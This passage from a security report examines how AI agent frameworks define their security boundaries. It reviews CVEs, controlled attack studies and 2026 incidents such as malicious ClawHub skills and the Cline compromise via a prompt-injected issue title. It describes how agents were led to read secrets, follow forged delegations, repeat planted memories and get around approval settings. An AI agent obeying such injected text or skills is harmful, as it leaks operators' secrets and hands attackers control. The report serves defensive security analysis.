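The JavaScript version had the same weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* adds that an attacker could use prompt injection to plant the data in a model's response, and that under one setting this could expose secrets. The weakness came from assuming that an application can trust data it saved itself. The failure was inside LangChain's boundary, because LangChain's developers had promised to keep the library's objects separate from everything else. Application developers could not have fixed it by setting tool permissions.

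LangGraph's advisories concern whether an application can trust the storage that holds its saved state. LangGraph stores checkpoints, which are records of an agent's progress, so that a run can resume later. In November 2025, GCVE's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) described a high-severity flaw in loading them. An attacker who got the application to save certain content might be able to run code when the application loaded it again. Because the attacker needed no access to the storage, the flaw was again in LangChain's own code.

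GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), from March, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), from June, describe flaws that require much more of the attacker. To exploit either one, the attacker must already be able to change the stored checkpoints without permission. The maintainers call both issues defence in depth, meaning an extra layer of protection in case another fails. They wrote in the June advisory that they knew of no practical way to reach that flaw in existing deployments. For the March flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that records no known exploitation.

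LangChain's maintainers assume that only authorised people can write to the store, so these two failures were outside any boundary the project claimed, but the maintainers still published advisories for them. OpenClaw, by contrast, closes reports that depend on write access to its own trusted files. Two projects with the same weakness could therefore have different numbers of advisories, and the one that discloses more would look less secure.

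### Hermes Agent

Outsiders have recorded many flaws in Hermes Agent that Nous Research's policy would exclude. Two CVEs from May 2026 concern its scanners. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) covers a weakness in the scanner that checks skills for suspicious instructions. *CVE-2026-9366* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a weakness in the scanner that checks project files for prompt injection. According to both entries, Nous Research did not respond when contacted.

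Nous Research describes the scan of project files as a boundary in its user guide but as a heuristic in its July policy, so whether a boundary failed depends on which document one reads. An operator who had read only the guide would reasonably see these CVEs as failures of a promised boundary.

vuln.today's *Hermes Agent* lists CVE-2026-11461, which let one authorised user resume another user's session because the software did not check who owned it. In an older copy of its guide, Nous Research promises that "sessions cannot access each other's data or state". Under the policy, however, all permitted callers are trusted equally, so the flaw crossed no boundary.

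The October case is much clearer. stack.watch's *Nousresearch Hermes Agent* lists an authentication bypass in the part of Hermes Agent that receives automated messages from other services, with a CVE dated 21 October and a severity of 7.5. Nous Research promises that network-facing connections will refuse callers without permission, so this was a failure of an enforced control and falls inside the project's security boundary, whichever of its documents is used to define it.

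Two other flaws fall between these cases. Before version 0.16.0, Hermes Agent saved conversation histories and secrets in files that any user of the same computer could read, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53870* (2026). That is harmless if the operator is the computer's only user. Nous Research names the operating system as its boundary against the model but makes no comparable promise about other users of the computer. However, the operating system would have kept other users out if Hermes Agent had set the file permissions correctly, and the maintainers fixed the defect.

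vuln.today's *Nousresearch* lists the other flaw, CVE-2026-71963, from September. Once the operator had opened a hostile repository and sent any message, the repository could run commands on the operator's computer. Hermes Agent's own routine check of the repository triggered the commands, so the attacker did not have to fool the model. The whole-process isolation that Nous Research requires for such content would have protected the rest of the computer, but not the keys for model services, which the agent needs inside the sandbox. The maintainers released a patch.

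### OpenCode

OpenCode's maintainers make users responsible for securing its server mode, on the grounds that it is optional and off by default. However, NVD's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), dated 12 January, reports that before version 1.0.216, OpenCode automatically started a server that required no password. Any program on the same computer, or a website the user visited, could use this server to run commands with the user's permissions.

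The surviving copy of the policy dates from February or earlier, so the maintainers may have written the passage about server mode after fixing the flaw. Either way, users cannot be responsible for a server they never chose to start, because that choice was the only justification for leaving security to them. The flaw also had nothing to do with the permission prompts, because requests to the server did not have to pass through the agent.

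According to OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026), the researcher who found the flaw reported it by email on 17 November 2025, following the security policy of a related OpenCode package, and received no reply. The advisory appeared about eight weeks after the email.

The listing *anomalyco opencode Vulnerabilities* has two CVEs for OpenCode, while stack.watch lists 41 for Hermes Agent in 2026. This difference is poor evidence that OpenCode is safer. OpenCode's maintainers don't promise a sandbox, so researchers have no sandbox escapes to report. They also ban AI-generated reports and left at least one valid report unanswered. Hermes Agent's total includes failures of scanners that its maintainers never claimed would stop an attacker.

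## What controlled tests of the frameworks found

Maintainers decide which flaws become advisories, so OpenClaw's 470 advisories include few attacks of the kinds its policy excludes. In a controlled test, researchers choose the attacker and the settings, and they can count an attack as successful even if the maintainers would not call it a vulnerability. Four studies from 2026 tested LangChain, OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, OpenCode and other projects this way. Every project failed against at least one attack when run with default or permissive settings. Controls outside the model usually stopped the attacks they were built for when enabled, but some approval settings had no effect.

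### Attackers and assumptions

Lazer and colleagues ran twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, OpenClaw and AutoGen, a Microsoft library for teams of cooperating agents. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious skills could lead 11 open-source agents to do harm. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined what LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP do to limit an agent whose model an attacker controls.

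Each study tests an assumption that maintainers make in their policies.

| Study | Attacker | Method | Assumption tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazer and colleagues | Someone who can supply instructions, documents or memory entries, or pose as another agent | Gave all four frameworks the same attacks and the same model | An agent may do whatever its tools allow, so developers control it by choosing and limiting the tools (LangChain) |
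| Pirch and colleagues | Someone allowed to message the agent, or the author of a skill | Ran each agent in a virtual machine and monitored the operating system for the attack's effect | Everyone who can message an agent trusts everyone else who can (OpenClaw) |
| Wang and colleagues | The author of a skill that the operator has installed | Generated test skills and checked whether their text caused a harmful action | Operators review skills, which then count as trusted (OpenClaw and Hermes Agent) |
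| Dantuluri and Sundi | Anyone who controls the model's output | Ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification | Developers will add the authorization checks that a library lacks (LangChain) |

The researchers worked in isolated test environments and did not attack anyone's real system.

### No default check on individual tool calls

A developer who builds an agent with a library decides which tools it has. That leaves open whether the agent may use a given tool for the current task, on a particular file or for a particular payment. Dantuluri and Sundi looked for a default check of this kind. They considered four dangers:

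- an agent misuses authority that it legitimately has;
- a thief reuses a stolen credential;
- an agent gains powers that its task does not require;
- a compromised sub-agent can do far more than its share of the work calls for.

Dantuluri and Sundi derived eight requirements from these. For example, an agent that delegates work should be able to pass on only part of its own authority, and something other than the model should decide whether an action is allowed. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default and had no built-in confinement. Dantuluri and Sundi also replaced the model in LangGraph with a script to test only the framework, and LangGraph did not block tool calls outside the agent's task.

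MCP did somewhat better. The July 2026 version of its authorization rules ties each access token to one server, so a token stolen from one server does not work on another. The rules also build on OAuth, a common standard for granting access that supports short-lived tokens, but they do not limit what one agent can delegate to another.

The evidence is uneven, since only the LangGraph result comes from running the software. The CrewAI and AutoGen results come from inspecting code, which can show that a control is missing but not how a finished application would behave. The MCP ratings depend on how Dantuluri and Sundi read the specification, and these differ between two of their tables on three of the eight requirements (key rotation, revocation and audit).

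Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product that supplies such controls. They built an authorization broker that blocked all four dangers and compared it with a "default runtime" that blocked none. They had built that runtime without the controls, so it was almost certain to fail. They have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

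A separate audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), supports their finding on LangGraph. It examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All four let developers choose which tools to offer, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are permitted. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's ordinary process for running tools changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's because LangChain checked only that the account number was in the correct format. Mellafe Zuvic also proposes a control to fill this gap, but readers can check the claim about the gap against the public code.

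The maintainers could accept these findings without changing their policies. As Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge, none of the three libraries claims to be an authorization system, and LangChain already leaves such limits to developers.

### What misled agents did with their tools

Lazer and colleagues show what can happen when a developer supplies tools without limiting their use to the task.

| Category | What the attacker tried | Result |
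|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Four wordings, in the user's request or in a document | Three failed everywhere; the fourth led LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw to open a secret file, but none revealed it |
| Access to files | Combining permitted tools to read a secret | Succeeded on all four |
| | Redirecting a file link after the permission check | Succeeded on all four |
| | Requesting a path outside the permitted folder | Failed on all four |
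| Running commands | Injecting a shell command | Failed on all four |
| | Passing an encoded instruction to a component with more powers | Succeeded on three, partly on LangChain |
| | Passing a harmful command from a planning agent to an executing one | Failed on all four |
| Memory | Planting false claims in the conversation | 66.9% to 92.8% of answers repeated them |
| | Planting false records in long-term memory | 45.1% to 49.3% of answers repeated them |
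| Other agents | Forging a delegated request, or a reviewer's approval | Both succeeded on all four without checks, and neither did with them |

The researchers report success rates only for the memory experiments. For the others, they report one outcome per framework, so readers can't distinguish an attack that works every time from one that works occasionally.

The prompt injection that worked presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and false claims of authority both failed. Mellafe Zuvic describes a similar pattern in a comparison of models. The model GLM-4.7 attempted a forbidden action in every trial when the attacker's text presented it as part of the user's task, and in 28% of trials when the request was crude. Injected text may therefore look much like ordinary task instructions, which probably makes it harder for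 a filter or a human reviewer to spot.

The experiment with combined tools most directly tests LangChain's position. The agent's task was to summarise a report, but it also had tools for reading, encoding and writing files. On all four frameworks, an attacker's instruction led the agent to use these tools to read a secret. A developer could have prevented this by leaving the tools out, but an agent that needs them for other tasks would require limits on their use for each task.

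The file-link experiment is weaker evidence about the frameworks. An agent checked that a link led to a permitted file, Lazer and colleagues redirected the link, and the agent then read the file at the new location. In the LangChain test, the permission check was in the test application, not in the library, so the result shows a mistake that developers could easily make rather than a defect in LangChain. They did not test Deep Agents, which has its own check on links.

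Messages between agents caused the most complete failure. An attacker hid a delegated request in an ordinary project summary and claimed administrative authority for it. One agent passed the request to a second agent with more powers, which read a protected file and put its contents in the final report. The attack worked on all four frameworks when nothing checked whether the first agent was entitled to make the request.

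### Agents that several people share

Pirch and colleagues wanted to see how a project's priorities affect its security, so they chose the agent with the most GitHub stars for each of four design approaches.

- OpenClaw aims for broad functionality and ease of use.
- IronClaw is a reimplementation of the same idea that makes security a primary goal.
- Nanobot keeps its code small, so that people can review it more easily.
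- NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The attackers knew the source code and default settings but had no direct access to the host computer. The researchers restored each virtual machine to the same state before every attack and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

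| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and programs run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of the host and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
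| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw failed every test. Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's better result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features, which made four attacks inapplicable. But Nanobot had just as few failures, even though more of the attacks applied to it. The researchers had switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default but recommended by the project.

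Two attacks worked on all four agents. A user could get the agent to reveal a secret another user had told it, or to send messages to people outside the conversation. NemoClaw's container did not prevent the leak, probably because it separates the agent from the host computer, while both users' conversations are inside the container.

All four agents also share a design weakness. They put trusted and untrusted data into the same context, and none deliberately isolates one tool's results from the next tool call. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs and labelling that data with its source. Microsoft's FIDES already labels data this way, but the study did not include it.

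OpenClaw's maintainers could probably decline most of these 16 findings under the project's policy. Eleven of the attacks begin with a person allowed to message the agent, and the other five begin with a skill. The policy treats both as trusted, and the maintainers close reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway. One possible exception is an attack in which a user made the agent change its own settings to disable security measures, because the maintainers have treated the guard on those settings as a security boundary.

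The tests still show how much OpenClaw's assumption matters. A stranger who takes over one colleague's chat account would be in the same position as the attacker in these eleven tests. On default settings, the stranger could read other people's conversations, collect credentials and alter the agent's code.

### False memories

Lazer and colleagues planted false claims in an agent's conversation, for example in what looked like a handover note. OpenClaw repeated the claims least often, in 66.9% of answers, and AutoGen most often, in 92.8%. OpenClaw was also the least accurate without planted claims, at 61%, compared with 88% to 91% for the other three frameworks. It may therefore have repeated fewer false claims because it tends to miss information in the conversation, whether true or false.

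The results for long-term memory are harder to interpret. The agents retrieved a planted record for 82.3% of the queries but repeated its claim in fewer than half of their answers. Even without an attack, their accuracy on clean records was only 24% to 33%. The reported "false poison rate" was 18% to 25%, which is presumably the share of answers that matched a false claim by chance. If so, planting the records roughly doubled that share or increased it somewhat more, a smaller effect than the 82.3% figure suggests.

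These experiments used a memory store that the researchers had built, so they did not test OpenClaw's trust in its own memory files. Pirch and colleagues tested that more directly by installing a malicious skill that overwrote the agent's memory. The attack worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The skill's author needed no access to the host, only an operator who would install the skill.

### What installed skills can do

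Wang and colleagues define a trust failure by what happens to text that comes from a skill. Such text may reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the framework has validated the text for that operation;
- the user has consented to that kind of use;
- the framework still knows where the text came from when it decides whether to allow the operation.

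If none of them holds, it is a trust failure.

Wang and colleagues looked for such failures by searching the source code of 11 agents for routes from a skill's text to a sensitive operation. They found 1,566 routes. A language model then wrote plausible skills, each containing a unique marker, to test these routes. The researchers counted a vulnerability only when the marker reached the operation by the expected route and the operation had a visible harmful effect, such as a change to a test file.

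The tests found 104 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent. OpenClaw had 24, OpenCode 17 and Hermes Agent 16. Of the total, 49 let a skill's author run commands, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five sent network requests and one ran injected code. These counts are a poor way to rank the agents, because an agent with more tools has more routes to test.

The framework's handling of skills seems to contribute to the problem. When the researchers pasted the text of the same skills into an ordinary user message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked, and only one of OpenClaw's 24. OpenClaw gives the model a list of installed skills and instructs it to read and follow any that match the task, so the model receives a stranger's text with the framework's instruction to follow it. Some of the drop may be due to chance, however, because the researchers had selected skills that had already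 worked once, and a model does not behave the same way every time.

They also found that agents rarely use the origin of a skill's text to restrict it. In three agents, the framework uses the origin only to grant more approvals. For example, an optional OpenClaw setting lets programs that come with a skill run without asking the user.

Ordinary skills use many of the same routes. Wang and colleagues installed 633 real skills from public marketplaces and project repositories on compatible agents. In 25.1% of 2,963 runs, text from the skill reached one of the vulnerable operations. A useful skill may need to run commands, so this does not show that the skills were malicious. But the researchers made small edits to private copies and turned 15 of these cases into complete attacks, some of which stole credentials or gave the attacker control of the computer.

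Maintainers could reasonably object to calling these 104 cases vulnerabilities. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both expect operators to treat installed skills as trusted, so an agent that follows one is working as intended. The researchers' definition also excludes actions the user consented to, and an operator who tells an agent to approve everything has arguably consented. For OpenCode, the researchers had turned on an option with "dangerously" in its name that skips permission prompts. But they tested OpenClaw with a fresh configuration, so its 24 failures occurred under the default settings.

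### How much depends on the model

Lazer and colleagues got all their results with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In Mellafe Zuvic's comparison of 27 models, gpt-4o-mini attempted the attacker's unauthorised action in every trial. The average attempt rate was 60% for the twelve cheaper models and 19% for the fifteen flagship models. Lazer and colleagues' successful prompt injections may therefore be due more to gpt-4o-mini than to the frameworks. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

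A weak model can also make a framework look safer than it is. LangChain only partly failed the experiment with an encoded instruction, because the model decoded a file name incorrectly. A more capable model would probably have completed the attack.

Pirch and colleagues ran their main tests with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and repeated them on two of the agents with three others.

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw, out of 16 | Successful attacks on IronClaw, out of 12 |
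|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. Their results for IronClaw support this much better than those for OpenClaw, where GPT-5.5 cut the number of successful attacks by more than two-thirds. To save money, however, they did not adapt their prompts to overcome refusals on OpenClaw, which a determined attacker would do. On IronClaw, a simple change of wording overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's only refusal.

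Most of the remaining failures with GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw came from skills. Three of the five skill attacks still worked, compared with two of the eleven attacks by people messaging the agent. These numbers are small but consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that agents follow an installed skill more readily than the same text in a message.

A larger test also found big differences between models. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks against five leading models on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added defences. Between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and platform. Moving GPT-5.4 to SeClaw reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 22%, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was near 22% on every platform. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw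 against indirect prompt injection and attacks on stored data.

Attacks through malicious plugins succeeded every time on the platforms without added defences, whichever model was used, because a plugin's code can act without going through the model. SeClaw avoided these attacks partly by removing the feature that loads plugins bundled with skills.

### Sandboxes and authorization checks

A sandbox gave the clearest improvement in Pirch and colleagues' tests. Five of their attacks targeted the host computer or the agent's own files, for example by collecting credentials or rewriting the agent's code. All five worked on OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default. None worked on Nanobot once its sandbox was on. Only one worked on IronClaw, where a user could still change the configuration, and only one on NemoClaw, where a user could extract the system prompt. Pirch and colleagues attribute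 both failures to minor mistakes.

NemoClaw was also the only agent that blocked a request to an arbitrary web address, because its network filter runs outside the agent. Its sandbox and filter were much less useful against skill attacks. All five worked on NemoClaw, and all four that applied to Nanobot worked there. Most of these attacks targeted things inside the sandbox, such as the agent's memory or another skill's files.

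Lazer and colleagues likewise found that checks outside the model stopped particular attacks:

- checks on file paths, or the sandbox in OpenClaw's case, kept agents inside the permitted folder;
- LangChain's approval step stopped a destructive shell command after the model had already accepted the attacker's instruction;
- a detector stopped a command that would have given an outsider remote control of the computer;
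- an authorization check removed the forged request before it reached the agent with more powers;
- a separate verification step rejected the forged approval.

Some of these controls came with the frameworks, and the researchers wrote the others. They show that developers can add working checks to all four frameworks, which partly supports LangChain's view that adding checks is the developer's job. The detector is the least reassuring control because the planning agent had already passed the harmful command to the agent that could run it, and the detector might have missed a command written in a different form.

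### Approval settings that did not hold

Wang and colleagues tested approval prompts more thoroughly. Eight of their 11 agents had user-configurable approval controls, and these eight accounted for 89 of the 104 vulnerabilities. The researchers repeated the 89 attacks with the strictest approval settings they could use without a person present, so that the software would reject or hold any request for approval. For one of the eight, Pi Coding Agent, they had to add the control by adapting one of the project's examples.

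| Agent | Attacks that worked with permissive settings | Attacks that still worked with strict approval settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 89 | 31 |

About a third of the attacks still worked, but most of those were against OpenClaw. Of the 65 attacks on the other seven agents, nine (14%) still worked. Of the 58 attacks that no longer worked, the researchers found clear evidence that 40 were blocked. The other 18 may have failed by chance.

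In nine of the 31 surviving cases, the operator's setting covered the action but the software never checked the setting. Six were in Kimi Code CLI, a coding agent that accepted rules forbidding certain tools but never loaded them at startup, so an operator could write a rule, see no error and have no protection. The other three were in OpenClaw, where the default way of running a local command skipped the approval settings. The version tested was from May 2026. Under OpenClaw's policy that month, a report counted if it showed a bypass of one of the listed boundaries, which included approval. There is therefore a good case for treating these three as vulnerabilities under OpenClaw's own policy, unless its maintainers would exclude them because they began with a trusted skill.

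In the other 22 cases, the approval control worked as designed but did not cover the action. OpenClaw had 19 of these, because its approval settings apply to commands but not to the tools that read and write files. An operator who required approval for every command could still lose a private file to a malicious skill. OpenClaw has a separate setting that confines the file tools to the agent's workspace, but it is off by default and the researchers left it off. Turning it on would probably have stopped some of these attacks. In Hermes Agent, a rule that blocked all terminal commands did not cover a file-search tool that starts its own shell.

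The results do not match what the projects say about their own controls. OpenCode calls its permission system a convenience and not a security boundary, yet none of the 17 attacks worked when it was set to ask for permission. OpenClaw has described approvals as one source of its security boundaries, but 22 of 24 attacks got past or around them. OpenCode may do worse in practice, because nobody was present to answer the prompts during the test, and a tired or hurried user might click "allow".

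## What attacks on deployed systems show

In controlled tests, researchers pick attacks that probe a particular safeguard. The attackers that security companies observed in 2026 mostly used simpler methods. They disguised ordinary malware as skills, searched the internet for servers with weak access checks, and stole credentials. Prompt injection seems to have been decisive in only one of the well-documented cases, the compromise of the coding agent Cline.

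### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In late January 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then available on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. It found 341 malicious skills, about 12%, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes 314 malicious skills from one ClawHub account.

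Most of these skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube video summarisers. Their instructions had the user first install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was a version of Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi and VirusTotal identified the same two malicious files, one for Windows and one for Macs, so their counts probably overlap heavily.

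Other researchers used different counting rules. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) repeats a count by the security company Antiy. *Technical Report* (2026) includes only skills that its researchers confirmed by hand, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected real samples to build a test set.

| Source | Malicious skills | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, around 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub |
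| VirusTotal, 2 February | 314 | Skills from one account |
| Antiy, by 5 February, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | At least 1,184 | Skills from twelve accounts, one of which published 677 |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | ClawHub after it had grown to more than 10,700 skills |
| *Technical Report* | 76 | Hand-confirmed cases from a historical copy of ClawHub |
| *MalSkillBench* | 703 | Samples from public ClawHub repositories |

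The totals are uncertain because attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts. *Technical Report* counted these copies separately and, for lack of time, did not review every skill its software had flagged. None of the sources counted victims, and download figures do not reliably show how many there were, because the attackers inflated them to push their skills up the rankings. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* describes a malicious skill called "Twitter" as very popular, but its apparent popularity may also have been inflated.

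OpenClaw's policy treats an installed skill as trusted code, so harm from it is out of scope. The policy relies on operators to judge what they install, which was difficult in these attacks. A user who read a ClawHavoc skill would have seen the instruction to install a program, but legitimate skills often require similar setup steps. No antivirus engine flagged the skill that VirusTotal examined in detail, because the file contained almost no code. Koi also found two skills with a backdoor hidden in working code, which only someone able to read the code would have noticed.

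Many of the attacks did not depend on the agent. If users download and run the malware themselves, neither a sandbox around the agent nor a stronger model protects them. Of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, 609 (87%) delivered conventional malware. A few did something specific to agents, such as rewriting the agent's identity and goals. In the laboratory, Wang and colleagues tested skills whose text leads an agent to do harm, a different danger that has so far been less common in the collected samples.

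ClawHavoc was easy to run because anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill. In February, OpenClaw began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026), taking on part of the reviewing that its policy leaves to operators. Attackers soon adapted, and OpenSourceMalware (2026) found skills that sent users to an outside website for the malware, which left less in the skill for a scanner to detect. OpenClaw's GitHub repository also kept serving malicious skills after OpenSourceMalware had raised the problem several times.

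### OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet

OpenClaw's policy of 8 February 2026 excluded exposure to the public internet. One day later, the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard published a scan of exposed installations. Its *Beyond the Hype* lists 40,214 instances and 42,900 internet addresses in 82 countries. It flags 15,200 of the instances as apparently vulnerable to an attacker running code on the host.

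The widely repeated figure of 135,000 appears in a news story about the scan, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, not in that report. It is probably a later reading of SecurityScorecard's online dashboard, which updates every 15 minutes. The report seems to mix readings from different times. It links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier data breaches but gives a total of only 40,214 exposed instances. An unsigned review of the report, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), records only 549 instances with such a link, so SecurityScorecard evidently changed some figures after publication. The link means that the organisation hosting the server appears in past breach records, not that anyone had broken into the agent.

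Other scans support the general scale. The scanning company Censys found more than 21,000 exposed instances on 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026). Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that a scan by the security company Bitsight found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. By late March the count was about 500,000, with more than 15,000 directly exploitable, according to *ASTELD*. The 15,000 figure is so close to SecurityScorecard's February figure that *ASTELD* may have combined two scans. If it did not, the exploitable share fell from about 35% to 3%.

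A reachable control panel may require a password, so these totals overstate how many agents a stranger could use. The unsigned review checked OpenClaw's code from early February and found that the gateway refused outside connections unless the operator had set a password or token. But about 78% of the control panels in SecurityScorecard's scan still displayed one of the project's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot. Those installations probably lacked the security patches of 29 January, and some may also have lacked the password requirement.

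SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's defaults, writing that the software listens for connections from the whole internet when first installed. According to the review, this was true only of the project's Docker configuration, and an ordinary installation accepted connections only from the same computer. The difference affects how fair the exclusion is, because an operator who ran the supplied Docker configuration on a rented cloud server may have exposed the agent without deciding to, whereas one who deliberately opens the gateway to the internet has ignored the maintainers' advice.

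Neither of SecurityScorecard's two articles identifies an agent that an attacker took over this way. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, predicts only that somebody will try to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) from the exposed installations. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) states that researchers had confirmed active exploitation in several countries. But that summary is AI-generated, and the explanation below it refers to researchers demonstrating an attack, so the entry is weak evidence that criminals had carried one out.

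### Theft of configuration files

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, found a victim's OpenClaw files among data stolen from an infected computer. VPN Central's *Infostealer Malware Targets OpenClaw AI Secrets First Time* (2026) dates the theft to 13 February. The files included the agent's settings, gateway token and memory, as well as the device's private key.

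The malware copied files by type and folder name, including those in the agent's folder. It had no component designed for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, a data stealer in use since 2018. Hudson Rock documents one infection and does not report that anyone used the stolen files.

About two weeks before the theft, Koi had already found a skill plainly written for OpenClaw. Disguised as a weather tool, it read the agent's settings file and sent the contents to an outsider.

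OpenClaw treats the host computer as trusted, so a report about this theft would be out of scope. This is reasonable because malware with that access can also take the passwords saved in a browser. Hudson Rock points out that a thief elsewhere can use an agent's token only if the gateway is reachable. If the operator has exposed the gateway, a single infection could let an outsider control the agent until the operator replaces the token, even after the operator has removed the malware.

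### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised person used a compromised publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change was an installation script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The copy of OpenClaw was genuine and not malicious.

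The release stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes the blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines affected may be lower than the headline's figure, because one machine can download a package several times and automated build systems download packages too. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

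The attack apparently began with the AI agent that Cline's maintainers used to sort new GitHub issues. grith.ai reports that the attacker put instructions in an issue's title and the agent followed them. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* (2026) also traces the token to this sorting system, and adds that the maintainers had removed the system before the incident but had not revoked the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* instead lists the removal among the steps they took after the incident.

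Framework policies commonly assume that whoever deploys an agent will limit what it can reach. Cline's maintainers, who build agents themselves, still ran one that read text from strangers and gave an attacker a way to reach a publishing credential. Under LangChain's current rules, a framework's maintainers could decline a report of such an attack if the agent had used only the tools its developer allowed.

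Cline's approval prompts could not have stopped the script, because it ran when users installed the package, before they had started the agent.

### Exploited flaws in Langflow

Langflow, now owned by IBM, is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting components on screen. Attackers have exploited it repeatedly. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of active exploitation. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists six Langflow flaws that CISA had added to the catalogue by August 2026.

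| Flaw | Added to CISA's catalogue | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | Langflow did not require a login |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | Strangers could run code by building a public workflow |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | Langflow did not properly check where a request came from |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | A user could run an agent that belonged to someone else |
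| CVE-2026-0770 | 21 July 2026 | Langflow accepted program functions from an untrusted source |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | Strangers could run code on a default installation |

Reiter and colleagues, who work for VulnCheck, list six more vulnerabilities that VulnCheck considers exploited but CISA had not added. Only one of the twelve had a record of exploitation before 2026.

These are conventional flaws in access control and code handling, and most policies, including LangChain's and OpenClaw's, would accept reports of such flaws. Langflow's developers have less reason than OpenClaw's to regard internet exposure as misuse. Reiter and colleagues say Langflow is mainly deployed as a service that outsiders can reach, with a feature for sharing workflows publicly. Forkast (2026) adds that Langflow logs visitors in automatically by default, so exposed servers often require no login. *Active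 exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, an August alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), warned that the newest flaw in the table affected default deployments of versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0.

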